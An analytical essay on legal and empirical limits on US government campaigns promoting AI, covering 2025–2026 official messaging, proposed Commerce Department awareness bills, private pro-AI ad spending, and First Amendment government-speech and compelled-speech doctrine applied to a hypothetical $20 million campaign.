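# Legal and empirical limits on government campaigns to shape public attitudes toward AI

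## Government campaigns about AI: what they are and what has been tried

A government campaign about AI is an organized effort by public officials to change what people know, feel or do about the technology. Governments have run similar campaigns on army recruitment, seat belts, vaccination and nuclear power. US officials began promoting AI in 2025, presenting it mostly as a source of jobs and a race with China. They promoted it much more forcefully in September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies warned in public that the technology could turn catastrophic. American law restricts some of what officials may do in such a campaign. Its influence is also limited because people do not simply believe what a government tells them about a technology.

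### Promotion, risk communication and instruction

A promotional campaign about AI uses organized official messages to make people think better of it. Risk communication means telling people what a hazard is, how likely and how bad it is, and what they can do about it, so that they can judge for themselves. Neutral instruction, the usual aim of an AI literacy course, means teaching people how the technology works and how to use it without trying to change their opinion of it.

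A government campaign about medical advice from chatbots could use promotion, such as "AI puts a doctor's knowledge in every American's pocket." It could use risk communication, such as "Chatbots sometimes get a dose wrong but sound just as sure, so ask a pharmacist before changing yours." It could also use instruction, such as "A chatbot writes its answer from patterns in a very large body of text and may not have looked anything up."

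In practice, AI literacy education, risk communication and promotion overlap, mostly because of what a writer leaves out. A literacy course is promotion if every worked example ends well. An official who gives an accurate figure for a small risk moves from risk communication into promotion by adding that serious people stopped worrying long ago. An advertisement can also teach viewers something true, for example by showing a nurse catching a chatbot's mistake. What an agency measures afterwards is a good clue to its purpose. Testing whether viewers can now recognize a cloned voice on the phone suggests teaching, while polling them on whether they feel better about AI suggests promotion.

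### What federal officials have said since 2025

Donald Trump had not campaigned on AI, and his White House had to find a political message for it after he took office, as the news site Semafor noted in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* The White House focused first on jobs, and the AI plan it released in July 2025 included apprenticeships, retraining and AI literacy programs. By December, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025), it was arguing that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, and that building data centers and their power supply would create jobs in manufacturing, construction and energy.

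The most careful version of this case is *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published on January 21, 2026, by the Council of Economic Advisers, the office that gives the president economic analysis. The report's estimates of how much AI will add to GDP range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. The council attributes this range to uncertainty and calls the evidence on jobs mixed. One study found falling employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service. Others found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment, and another found job losses in some sectors and gains in others.

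Their optimism about jobs rests on Jevons' paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. When people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it in total. For this to happen with labor, three conditions must all hold. AI has to make workers more productive, the savings have to reach customers as lower prices, and customers have to buy so much more that firms need extra workers. The economists add that AI could break the historical pattern if it came to work as independently as people do, and their analysis largely leaves out AI that can do every human task.

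Much of that would pass as neutral instruction, but some of it would not. The Council credits the administration with laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" and ends with a review of the president's actions, so Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the paper as advocacy for his policies as well as a set of metrics. AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, which the Council says seems to rule out the lowest long-run estimates. That inference is somewhat optimistic, because spending on data centers adds to GDP while the building lasts, and the low estimates largely concern lasting gains in productivity.

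Eight months later, on September 14, 2026, the president left the economics aside. In a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform, he wrote that the claim that AI will "take over the World" is "a Hoax", as quoted by the left-leaning site Raw Story in *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He put fear of AI in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, as Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*, and he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he spoke by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage, and said, "The robots will not be taking over" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

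About a week later, Trump was less categorical, promising to "cherish" AI and "watch over it" while also "looking for BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). The last phrase is a small concession that there may be something bad to find.

Agency accounts also took part. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and boasted that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways to do the most good, and people close to it have funded and staffed a good deal of AI safety work. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, treated such posts as a campaign. They are odd as promotion because they contain almost nothing about how AI helps people. Instead, the government tries to raise AI's standing by lowering that of the people who worry about it, a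 practice with legal limits of its own. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal agencies are getting more attention on social media*, reported that federal accounts draw far more engagement on X than they did in the last year of the Biden administration, and also more criticism.

The name of the technology also became part of the message. In October a State Department cable told staff to use "super intelligence", the president's new term for AI, in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not in legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The term is a strange choice for anyone hoping to calm the public, because in January the Council of Economic Advisers had used "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans, the kind of AI that worries people.

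### Two bills for a Commerce Department campaign

In May 2025, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Kelly introduced S. 1699, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, in the U.S. Senate. Within 180 days of its passage, the Secretary of Commerce would have to start a campaign on how common AI is in daily life and on "AI consumer literacy". The sponsors define this as understanding what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and being able to use information about AI products to make responsible decisions about them. This is a usable definition of neutral instruction, and it leaves the decision with the consumer.

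The duties are specific. The Secretary would have to:

- explain people's legal rights where AI is concerned;
- help them tell human-made media from machine-made media, deepfakes included;
- warn older people and other likely targets about AI-enabled scams;
- publish advice on protecting personal data;
- spread the core messages through television, radio and the internet, advertisements included.

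Private or nonprofit organizations could help with distribution. The Secretary would report to two congressional committees every year. The campaign would end after five years, and the bill would authorize no new money for it.

The bill would not ensure a balanced campaign. The words "benefits" and "risks" appear in its long title, which states its purpose, but in none of its operative clauses. Those clauses cover productivity tools and "workforce opportunities" for people with AI skills, but not the loss of jobs to AI or the catastrophic risks that the September posts were about. The Secretary could meet every listed duty with cheerful material and a warning about phone scams. The required measures of success would not show this imbalance. The Secretary must track how many people the campaign reaches, how much they engage with it, whether they adopt good practices and whether they like the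 materials. The Secretary could also measure whether people understand AI better, but the bill does not require it.

The bill's sponsors emphasized different aims in statements that the trade site FedScoop collected in *With trust in AI flagging, senators want Commerce to lead education campaign*. Rounds spoke of the opportunity to "embrace" AI and of keeping the country ahead in adopting it. Schatz spoke of taking advantage of the tools while "staying vigilant" to fraud. Rounds's aim is closer to promotion and Schatz's to risk communication, and the same bill would have to serve both.

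Representative Nanette Barragán introduced a House version with much the same duties, H.R. 7151, on January 20, 2026, the day before the White House published its economic paper. The bill tracker congress.wiki shows no progress since then. Its analysis of the bill lists the risk that uneven consultation could produce one-sided guidance and reduce public trust in the campaign.

### Private campaigns with the same message

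The largest sums announced for promoting AI are private. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that the Innovation Council, run by former Trump White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, set out to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda during the 2026 midterm elections. The law does not require the group to disclose its donors, and Budowich does not plan to. A separate group, backed by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

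Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that someone has likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to share articles that favor the AI industry, apparently through a marketing firm named Urban Legend. It found that most of the posts carry no sign of payment, and it links some of these efforts to a group called Innovation Council Action. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI companies, and it presents the payments as probable rather than proved.

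The legal limits on government campaigns do not apply to any of this. The First Amendment restrains the government and protects private speakers, so Budowich's group may praise AI as one-sidedly as it likes, and the rules on agency spending concern public money. The limits could apply if an agency paid the group or directed its work. Viewers will have more trouble telling the group's messages from the government's. The president's statement that America "started the AI race" and will win it, for example, appears both on the Innovation Council's website and in the introduction to the Council of Economic Advisers' paper. Anyone who later tries to measure an official campaign's effect on public opinion will have to separate it from the effect of similar private advertising.

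### The officials' reasons and the critics' worries

The reason officials give most often is competition with China. They argue that if fear of AI leads to laws that slow American companies, Chinese companies will not slow down with them. The Pentagon's top AI officer called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Officials next cite economic growth and the stock market, which AI companies have driven up and which the administration fears a slowdown could sink (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

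Officials also say that the fears are false. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, says a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactures them. An official who sincerely believes this has a legitimate reason to speak up. Governments correct rumors about vaccines and bank failures, and nobody expects them to be neutral when they do. A writer in the conservative magazine City Journal wants the administration to speak up more and to do it locally, with campaign stops that show off data center construction and the well-paid jobs that come with it.

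Critics doubt that the posts correct anything. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit a much wider anxiety before it leads to legislation, and reports the worry that the attacks will break up a bipartisan agreement on AI rules that was quietly forming. Wu (2025), writing for Tech Policy Press, objected that promising people jobs does not give workers any power over how AI changes their work. An analysis in Fortune (2025) noted that data centers need many workers to build them but relatively few afterwards, and that voters had begun to blame them for higher electricity bills.

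Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes misinformation researchers' objections to altered images on White House accounts. The dispute was unrelated to AI promotion, but an agency that posts doctored pictures as jokes may be less credible when it vouches for a technology.

Much of this quarrel depends on whether the fears are exaggerated. If they are, the September posts are a crude correction, but if not, officials are talking people out of precautions they need. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the posts began. The posts may have had little to do with that, because the industry's own warnings were widespread in the same weeks.

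### The example campaign

The real efforts are scattered and hard to judge, so a single fictional campaign is easier to assess against the law and the evidence. In this example, the Department of Commerce spends $20 million to tell Americans that AI is safe and will create jobs. The department buys television spots, pays online creators to carry the message, posts it on agency accounts and supplies schools with classroom materials built around it.

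The example campaign uses the same agency and most of the same channels as S. 1699. Its message is the officials' own and goes well beyond what the president's economists wrote in January 2026. The economists attached conditions to their forecast about jobs, and the campaign includes none. The word "safe" is even vaguer, since a viewer could take it to cover anything from a chatbot's medical advice to the survival of humanity.

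Someone asked to judge the example campaign would need answers to these questions:

1. May the government take one side of a live political dispute in this way, or does the First Amendment stand in the way?
2. Can it make a teacher, a broadcaster or an AI company carry the message, or help to pay for it?
3. What may officials say about people who publicly dispute the message, and what may they do to them?
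4. May the $20 million come out of public funds, and does it matter whether viewers know who paid the creators?
5. What have earlier federal persuasion campaigns achieved, some of them with far more money?
6. What happened when governments promoted nuclear power and genetically modified food to a wary public?
7. Would the spots change anyone's opinion of AI, or could they cause a backlash, meaning a shift away from the message compared with people who never got it?
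8. If the government later has to warn people about an AI hazard, will they still listen?
9. How could the department find out whether the campaign worked, and how should it report a disappointing result?

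## Whether the First Amendment lets the government promote a technology

The First Amendment's Free Speech Clause would almost certainly not stop the Commerce Department from running the example campaign. The clause, which forbids "abridging the freedom of speech", limits what the government may do to other people's speech. If the department buys a television spot praising AI, people who dislike AI can still write, march, advertise and vote as they did before.

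A government can both regulate private speech and speak for itself. If a city opens its park to rallies and turns away only the group that opposes data centers, it commits viewpoint discrimination, which means treating private speakers differently because of the opinion they express. The mayor may still give a speech in that park in favor of data centers without giving opponents a turn to speak. Lawyers call this government speech, meaning that the message is the government's own.

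Supreme Court justices have defended this rule mostly on practical grounds. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), Justice Samuel Alito recalled the millions of posters that urged Americans to enlist and buy bonds during the Second World War. Nobody thought the government also had to produce posters against enlisting. In *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Boston could hardly congratulate the Red Sox if it also had to pass on the views of disappointed Yankees fans. Any agency with a policy prefers some opinions to others, so a duty of neutrality would leave it with very little to say. Most of the litigation is therefore about whether a message is the government's or a private speaker's.

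### Clinics and the power to pay for one side

The government speech doctrine is usually traced to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The case concerned health department regulations that barred federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Clinics and doctors called this viewpoint discrimination, because the projects still had to give patients information that favored continuing a pregnancy.

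The majority disagreed, reasoning that the government had chosen to fund one activity and could do so without funding the alternative. When Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy to encourage democratic principles abroad, they noted, it did not also have to fund the promotion of communism and fascism. By the same logic, Congress could fund a campaign for AI without funding groups that want a pause.

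The majority in *Rust* did not describe the doctors' advice as the government's own speech, though later opinions explained the case that way. The majority also limited its reasoning to rules that, like these, covered only the funded project. A clinic could still perform abortions and argue for abortion rights through separate programs that it paid for itself. The majority contrasted this with an earlier law, which the Court had struck down, that barred any public broadcaster with a federal grant from editorializing at all, even with private money.

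### The beef advertisements

The closest case to a federal campaign for a technology concerns beef promotion. In 1985 Congress set out to improve the "image and desirability" of beef, and it had the Secretary of Agriculture collect one dollar for every head of cattle sold or imported. By 2005 the levy had raised more than $1 billion, much of it for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." In fiscal year 2000, the board that managed the money spent over $29 million on promotion within the United States, more than the entire budget of the example campaign.

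Ranchers from South Dakota and Montana sued, complaining that the advertisements presented all beef as the same while the ranchers were trying to persuade shoppers that American, grain-fed or Angus beef was better. They had a precedent in their favor, since in 2001 the Court had struck down a nearly identical levy for mushroom advertising, but in that case the government had argued too late that the advertising was its own speech. Two lower courts ruled for the ranchers.

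The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) describes in detail who made the beef advertisements, because the result depended on it. A 20-person committee, not the Secretary of Agriculture, designed the campaigns. Ten members came from a board of producers and importers appointed by the Secretary, and a federation of state beef councils named the other ten. The ranchers argued that such a committee spoke for an industry and not for the United States.

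Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that the government controlled the message from start to finish, so he did not need to decide what kind of body the committee was. Congress had set the theme by statute. Department officials attended the meetings where the committee developed its proposals, reviewed every advertisement for substance and wording, and rejected or rewrote some. The Secretary could remove any committee member and had final approval over every word. A government with this much control is still the speaker even if it gets help with the drafting. It also did not matter that the money came from ranchers instead of general taxes, because citizens have no First Amendment right to avoid paying for the government's own speech.

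Six justices voted for the government, but only five adopted this reasoning. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have upheld the levy as economic regulation. She was reluctant to call the advertisements government speech when the government, in its own name, was advising Americans to limit the kinds of fat found in beef. Scalia did not accept that the government would lose its protection by sending a mixed message, and he saw no mixed message here because the advertisements did not urge people to eat beef at every meal. The Commerce Department could make a similar reply if it told television viewers that AI is safe in the same month that another agency warned them about AI scams. The contrast would be embarrassing, but it would probably not give a critic a free speech claim.

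Many of the advertisements carried the line "Funded by America's Beef Producers", and Justice David Souter, in his dissent, thought nobody who read that would suspect that the federal government was behind them. He wrote that nobody who hears a commercial for Pepsi "thinks Uncle Sam is the man talking behind the curtain". Courts usually leave government speech alone because voters can punish officials for it, but officials who hide their control of an advertisement escape that punishment. Souter would therefore have required the government to put its name on the speech before it made a particular group pay for it.

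Scalia found no precedent for such a rule. In his view, the ranchers' rights depended on what the levy did to them, not on whether the audience knew who was speaking. Even Souter's rule would not have covered the example campaign, because he confined it to levies on a particular group and accepted that nobody could police every message funded by general taxes. But his reasoning extends beyond that rule, because voters who do not know that the Commerce Department paid for a spot cannot hold the department accountable for it, whatever fund the money came from.

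The ranchers also argued that the tagline made them appear to endorse the advertisements. The statute did not require the tagline, and the trial record contained almost nothing on whether viewers connected it with any actual rancher, so the majority did not decide what would happen if someone proved such a connection. It did suggest that an organization might have a valid objection if viewers wrongly took the message for its own. Justice Clarence Thomas went further and wrote that the government may not attribute an unwanted message to people, whether or not they paid for it. He thought it would be compelled speech if West Virginia, which had once tried to make schoolchildren salute the flag, forced an objecting parent to take out an advertisement with the Pledge of Allegiance and present it as a message from his children. If the Commerce Department ended an advertisement with "A message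 from America's nurses", a real nurses' association would have a decent case.

### Monuments, license plates, trademarks and flags

In each of the next four cases, the government had given a place to a message made by private people and refused someone else who asked for the same treatment. Officials could choose which messages to accept if the speech was the government's, but if it was private, refusing someone because of their opinion was viewpoint discrimination.

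*Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) concerned a Utah town park with 15 permanent displays. Private donors had given at least 11 of them, including a Ten Commandments monument. Summum, a small religious group, offered a monument to its Seven Aphorisms, and the town declined it. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the town. The Court reasoned that people who see a monument in a city park assume the city wants it there, and that the town had chosen each monument and taken ownership of most of them. The town did not have to pass a resolution adopting any particular meaning.

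*Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015) extended the idea to specialty license plates. Private groups proposed the designs, and a state board rejected the one from the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Five justices decided that the plates were government speech because states had long used plates to carry messages, the public connects plates with the state, and the board reviewed every design. According to the summary at the head of the decision, the Free Speech Clause may still limit a government that tries to force private people to carry its message. Two years later, in *Tam*, Alito wrote that *Walker* probably marked the outer limit of the doctrine.

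In *Tam* itself, the Court rejected the government's argument that registering a trademark turned it into government speech. The Patent and Trademark Office had refused to register the name of an Asian American rock band, the Slants, because it considered the name disparaging. Alito wrote that if registration had that effect, the government was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", since the register includes both "Global Warming Is Good" and "A Solution to Global Warming". Examiners do not write or edit trademarks, and ordinarily they do not consider whether they agree with them.

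Boston lost in 2022 for much the same reason. Between 2005 and 2017 the city let private groups raise about 50 different flags at 284 ceremonies outside City Hall, and it had no record of refusing any until it turned down a Christian flag. In *Shurtleff* the Court looked at the three kinds of evidence used in the license plate case. The history of flags at government buildings favored the city. The public's likely perception did not settle the matter, because a passerby might think the flag was official or might notice the private ceremony below. The most important fact was that the city had exercised no control over the flags. The employee who handled applications had never asked to see one in advance. The flags were therefore private speech, and the city had discriminated by viewpoint.

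Breyer described these factors as aids to judgment, not a formula to apply mechanically. They help courts decide whether the government means to speak for itself or to regulate what others say.

### Each part of the example campaign

Most of the campaign's channels raise little First Amendment difficulty. The table applies the three factors to each channel, dividing the television spots by whether they carry a label and the creators by whether they follow a script.

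| Part of the campaign | History | Who the audience would think is speaking | Government control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television spots that name the department | Long: war posters, beef | The government | Every word | Government speech |
| Television spots with no sponsor named | Long | Probably an AI company | Every word | Government speech |
| Posts on agency accounts | Short online, long in print | The agency | Every word | Government speech |
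| Classroom materials | Long: public schools choose what to teach | The school or the department | The text, but not the lesson | Government speech |
| Creators who read an approved script | Some: hired spokespeople | The creator | Every word | Probably government speech |
| Creators who use their own words | Little | The creator | Little or none | Probably private speech |

The unlabeled spot would probably be government speech even though it would fail the perception factor. The beef advertisements in *Johanns* had the same defect, but the majority said that the viewer's impression was not the correct focus. In *Shurtleff*, the majority counted that impression as evidence, and the justices have never fully reconciled the two cases. *Johanns* is the closer match where officials have approved every word.

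An agency's own social media posts are government speech, but the replies are the speech of the people who write them. If the department invited the public to send in videos about AI, posted whatever arrived, and then refused videos from people who had lost work to AI, it would have much the same problem Boston had with its flagpole. The Court noted that a city can easily avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what it wants to express and putting that in writing. San Jose had a written policy stating that its flagpoles were not a forum for the public and listing the flags it would fly.

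Paid creators are the hard case because audiences value them for sounding like themselves. Suppose the department sends a popular cooking channel a script about how AI plans meals, edits it twice and approves the final video. The creator agreed to the job, and the words are the department's. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in *Shurtleff* but disliked the three factors, proposed a test under which the video would also be government speech. He defined government speech as a message that someone with official authority has formulated and that an authorized person delivers on the government's behalf. A private person can be that authorized person by taking on the role voluntarily, as the creator did here.

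Suppose instead that the department pays the channel $10,000 to make a video on "how AI fits into your life" and never looks at it. Under Alito's test, the video is private speech that the government subsidizes, because nobody has authorized the cook to speak for the United States. The control factor leads to the same conclusion, because the department chose only the topic.

Classing the video as private speech would not make the payment unconstitutional. *Rust* allows the government to pay for a program with a defined purpose, and a department that picks a few enthusiastic creators by private negotiation has not opened a forum. The legal risk is greater if the department advertises grants for videos about AI in general and then turns down qualified applicants because their videos are critical. A rejected applicant would argue that the government was favoring some private opinions over others,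 and the department could not easily reply that the opinions were its own.

The contract with the creator could also cause a First Amendment problem if it restricts the creator's speech outside the project. A clause barring criticism of AI in the sponsored video restricts only the project, but a clause barring it on the creator's channel for a year restricts the person, including in videos made with the creator's own money. The broader clause resembles the ban on editorializing by public broadcasters, and it is probably the easiest way for the example campaign to lose a First Amendment case. Marketing contracts often include similar terms, so a department that used a standard influencer agreement could adopt one by accident.

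Officials therefore have an odd incentive to script the creators tightly. Tighter scripting makes officials safer under the Free Speech Clause, even though it misleads the audience more about whose opinion it is hearing. The legal risk in hiding the sponsor comes from the spending laws.

### Criticism of the doctrine

Most critics worry less about official advertising than about officials who pass censorship off as government speech. In *Shurtleff*, Alito gave the example of a British law that once required a license from the Lord Chamberlain, a royal official, to perform a play. The Lord Chamberlain had thorough control over what appeared on stage and kept several of George Bernard Shaw's plays from being performed, but nobody would say that the plays he approved became the Crown's own speech. Censors also control what others say, so government control alone cannot show that the government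 is speaking.

The EFF (2017), a digital rights group that filed a brief in *Matal v. Tam*, objected that the government speech doctrine works badly wherever official and private speakers mix, as they do among public employees and participants in government programs. LoMonte (2017), commenting on the case for the George Washington Law Review, compared the doctrine to a movie-monster blob that swallows speakers who thought they were safe. Justice John Paul Stevens joined the opinion in *Summum* but wrote separately that the few earlier decisions resting on this "recently minted" doctrine were of doubtful merit. He accepted *Summum*, which concerned a monument in a public park, because the decision excused no retaliation against private speakers and because people can see who owns a park.

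The trademark and flag decisions answered some of this by refusing to extend the doctrine. But in *Little v. Llano County* (2025), a plurality of the judges on the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi concluded that a public library speaks for the government when it chooses its books. On that view, a county that stocked the Commerce Department's booklets and threw out every book critical of AI would be engaging in government speech. The example campaign's spots and posts would count as government speech even under the narrowest version of the doctrine that any current justice has proposed, so a critic who agreed with everything Alito wrote would still have no case against them.

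### If the message is false

None of these decisions depended on whether the government was telling the truth. At least for now, the Free Speech Clause treats true and false official advertisements alike. This matters for the example campaign because the department would tell viewers that jobs are coming, although the president's own economists called the evidence on jobs mixed.

Other parts of the Constitution still apply. The majority in *Summum* mentioned the ban on establishing a religion, and Stevens added the guarantee of equal protection, which would matter if the spots insulted people of one race. The Due Process Clause, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, is the relevant text for lies about a technology.

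Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has done much of the work on where that line falls, including a 2019 book, *The Government's Speech and the Constitution*. She looks at how a government lie affects its targets. A lie can violate the Due Process Clause if it deprives someone of something the clause protects, as force or a legal order would. The standard example is police tricking a suspect into giving up her rights. A lie can also violate the Free Speech Clause if officials use it to silence or punish a speaker, for example by making a false accusation to get a critic fired.

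In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), an older case of the same type, a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions under the Due Process Clause. Similarly, if the Commerce Department's spots assured small employers that using AI to screen job applicants was legal, and the government then penalized an employer who had believed them, the employer could use the spots in its defense.

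A government ad that tells 100 million people AI is safe leaves many of them slightly misinformed, and some may vote or shop differently as a result. The harm to the country could be large, but the government has not deprived any single viewer of liberty or property. A viewer who sued would also need standing, which requires a harm that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A general grievance about dishonest government does not meet that requirement.

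Even serious physical harm may not be enough for a suit over false government assurances to succeed. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, rescue workers alleged that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and other officials had falsely assured them that the air at the World Trade Center site was safe. In *Lombardi v. Whitman* (2007), a federal appeals court dismissed the suit, holding that officials who weigh competing dangers in an emergency do not "shock the conscience", the standard for this kind of claim. The same court rejected a similar suit by residents and students the next year.

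In *Guertin v. Michigan* (2019), however, another appeals court let residents of Flint, Michigan, sue officials who had allegedly sent corrosive river water to their taps and then told them it was safe to drink. The difference seems to be that the Flint officials were accused of supplying the harmful water as well as calling it safe. The Commerce Department would be vouching for products that private companies sell, so someone who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would be in a position closer to that of the rescue workers. Patients would be closer to the position of the Flint residents if a veterans' hospital used a faulty diagnostic system on them and lied to them about its errors.

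### Corbin's proposal

In *The Unconstitutionality of Government Propaganda* (2020), Caroline Mala Corbin, also a law professor, argues that the Free Speech Clause itself should restrict some of these lies. She starts from the purposes of free speech, which on the usual accounts are to help citizens govern themselves, find out what is true and make up their own minds. Official falsehoods can damage all three, and they come from a speaker with more reach and authority than almost anyone else. If these purposes justify protecting private speech, she argues, they also justify restraining government speech that defeats them.

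She admits that the proposal is radical. In a 2020 post of the same title on the legal blog Take Care, about the president's false statements during the coronavirus pandemic, she acknowledged that current Supreme Court decisions apply the clause to government regulation of private speakers and not to the government's own speech. Norton (2021) responded to her in *Government Falsehoods, Democratic Harm, and the Constitution*.

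Corbin's best argument is that the usual American reasons for tolerating false speech don't apply when the government is the one restrained. Those reasons are the fears that a government with the power to punish falsehood would abuse it and that speakers would keep quiet to stay out of trouble. The argument is largely convincing for advertisements, because no citizen would lose the right to say anything if the Commerce Department became too cautious to run its ads.

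The case for Corbin's rule is less convincing for warnings. Officials who warn the public about a new hazard usually speak before the evidence is complete, and some of their warnings turn out to be wrong. If an agency announced that a certain AI model could help people make a pathogen, the model's seller might sue under Corbin's rule and call the announcement propaganda. Agencies might then delay warnings the public needs until they were certain. Limiting the rule to statements that officials knew to be false would reduce the problem, though litigation over what officials knew is slow and expensive for an agency even when it wins.

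Corbin's rule would also require judges to decide which claims are false, which would be hard with the example campaign. "AI will create jobs" is true if it means some jobs and disputed if it means more jobs than AI eliminates. A judge who ruled on the second meaning would have to settle a question on which the studies conflict. "AI is safe" is barely a factual claim. A court could test a more specific claim, such as "no one has ever been harmed by following a chatbot's advice." The rule would therefore catch careless officials but miss those who hired a competent advertising agency, because agencies are good at avoiding claims that can be checked.

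The last objection is about the role of courts. Government employees make claims about policy all day, and opponents could sue over any of them. The justices have said repeatedly that they cannot imagine a government functioning under such a burden. R Street Institute's *The EPA will keep funding the Chesapeake Bay Journal. Should it?* quotes Geoffrey Stone, a First Amendment scholar, as saying that "we tend to give broad leeway to the government's own propagandizing" and that judicial precedent against it is lacking. A lower court could not adopt Corbin's view on its own, and nothing in the Supreme Court's decisions since 2020 suggests that the justices want to.

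In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jamal Greene points toward a narrower limit. He considers campaigns to promote a policy or an industry an ordinary part of government, and he thinks they cannot be illegal in themselves. But he can imagine official speech so purely partisan or self-regarding that it exceeds the reasonable limits of state power. Applying that test would require identifying a campaign's purpose, which is often easier than determining whether a forecast about jobs is false. The example campaign would pass in its present form. It would be much harder to defend if the ads featured the president, ran only in contested states and stopped on election day.

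### Elections as the remedy

Without a constitutional rule, the main check is political. *Shurtleff* describes the Constitution as relying "first and foremost on the ballot box" to control what the government says. Voters who dislike the AI campaign can elect officials who will cancel it or spend the next $20 million on the opposite message.

The beef program had much of this accountability. Congress had written the basic message into a statute, the department had issued detailed rules after public notice and comment, and cattle producers had voted on whether to keep the levy. Scalia called these safeguards more than adequate, but he did not say what the minimum would be. The example campaign has fewer of them. S. 1699, the Senate bill for an AI awareness campaign, has not become law, so no statute would set the campaign's message. But Scalia did not think every message needed its own line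 in the budget, and a court would probably be satisfied with congressional oversight and a cabinet secretary who answers to the president.

Elections are a weak check on a government campaign about technology, because people cast one vote on AI advertising, immigration, taxes and everything else. The government would have spent the money before anyone could vote on it. The president cannot run for another term, although his party would still have something to lose. An election also works as a check only if voters know that the government was the speaker. Souter made this point about beef advertising, and it applies with more force to a creator whose followers think she just likes her chatbot. If the campaign succeeds in making people feel better about AI, it will also have influenced the voters who are supposed to judge it.

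Congress can act sooner. In a paper on government propaganda, John Maxwell Hamilton and Kevin Kosar argue that the members of Congress who write the budgets have to keep watch because courts offer few remedies. Congress could hold hearings on the advertisements, refuse to renew the funding, or require by statute that every advertisement and paid video name the department that paid for it, a rule Justice Souter could not persuade his colleagues to adopt.

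## Who can be made to carry or pay for the message

The Commerce Department may praise AI in its own name, but a campaign usually also needs teachers to hand out materials, stations to run the spots, staff to answer the mail, and someone to pay. Lawyers call it compelled speech when the government forces people to express a message that is not their own or, in some cases, to fund one. Private citizens have very strong protection against this, though people who have taken a government job or government money have less.

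### Citizens and schoolchildren

In 1940 the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag, according to FindLaw's *Does the First Amendment Protect Against Compelled Speech?* The Court reversed itself in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia was expelling children for refusing to salute, and their parents could face fines and jail. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official can "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force people to profess it.

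Jackson objected to making children declare a belief, not to teaching them about the flag or why people salute it. By the same reasoning, a public school may teach pupils why the government expects AI to create jobs and test their understanding, but it may not make them recite each morning that AI is safe. Courts read the rule against compelled belief fairly narrowly in classrooms. In *Wood v. Arnold* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a Christian pupil's objection to a worksheet that required her to fill in part of the Muslim declaration of faith, because the exercise tested her knowledge and did not ask her to accept the faith.

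In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to adults. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, was jailed for 15 days for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire license plates. The Court ruled that the state could not make him display a message he rejected on his car, even if most people agreed with it. New Hampshire could still print the motto on its own buildings. If a state put "Proud Home of American AI" on every standard plate today, drivers who objected could cover the slogan.

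### Companies that pay for advertising

Forcing people to pay for a message is less of an imposition than forcing them to say it, but the Supreme Court has had trouble deciding how much less. It decided three cases about farm advertising in eight years and reached a different result each time the facts changed.

In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a requirement that California fruit businesses pay for generic advertising. Federal marketing orders already made those businesses cooperate instead of competing, and Congress had exempted them from antitrust law, so the majority treated the advertising as part of that economic regulation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that paying to encourage people to eat California fruit could not "engender any crisis of conscience" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Fruit growers not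 protected from compelled advertising*, 1997).

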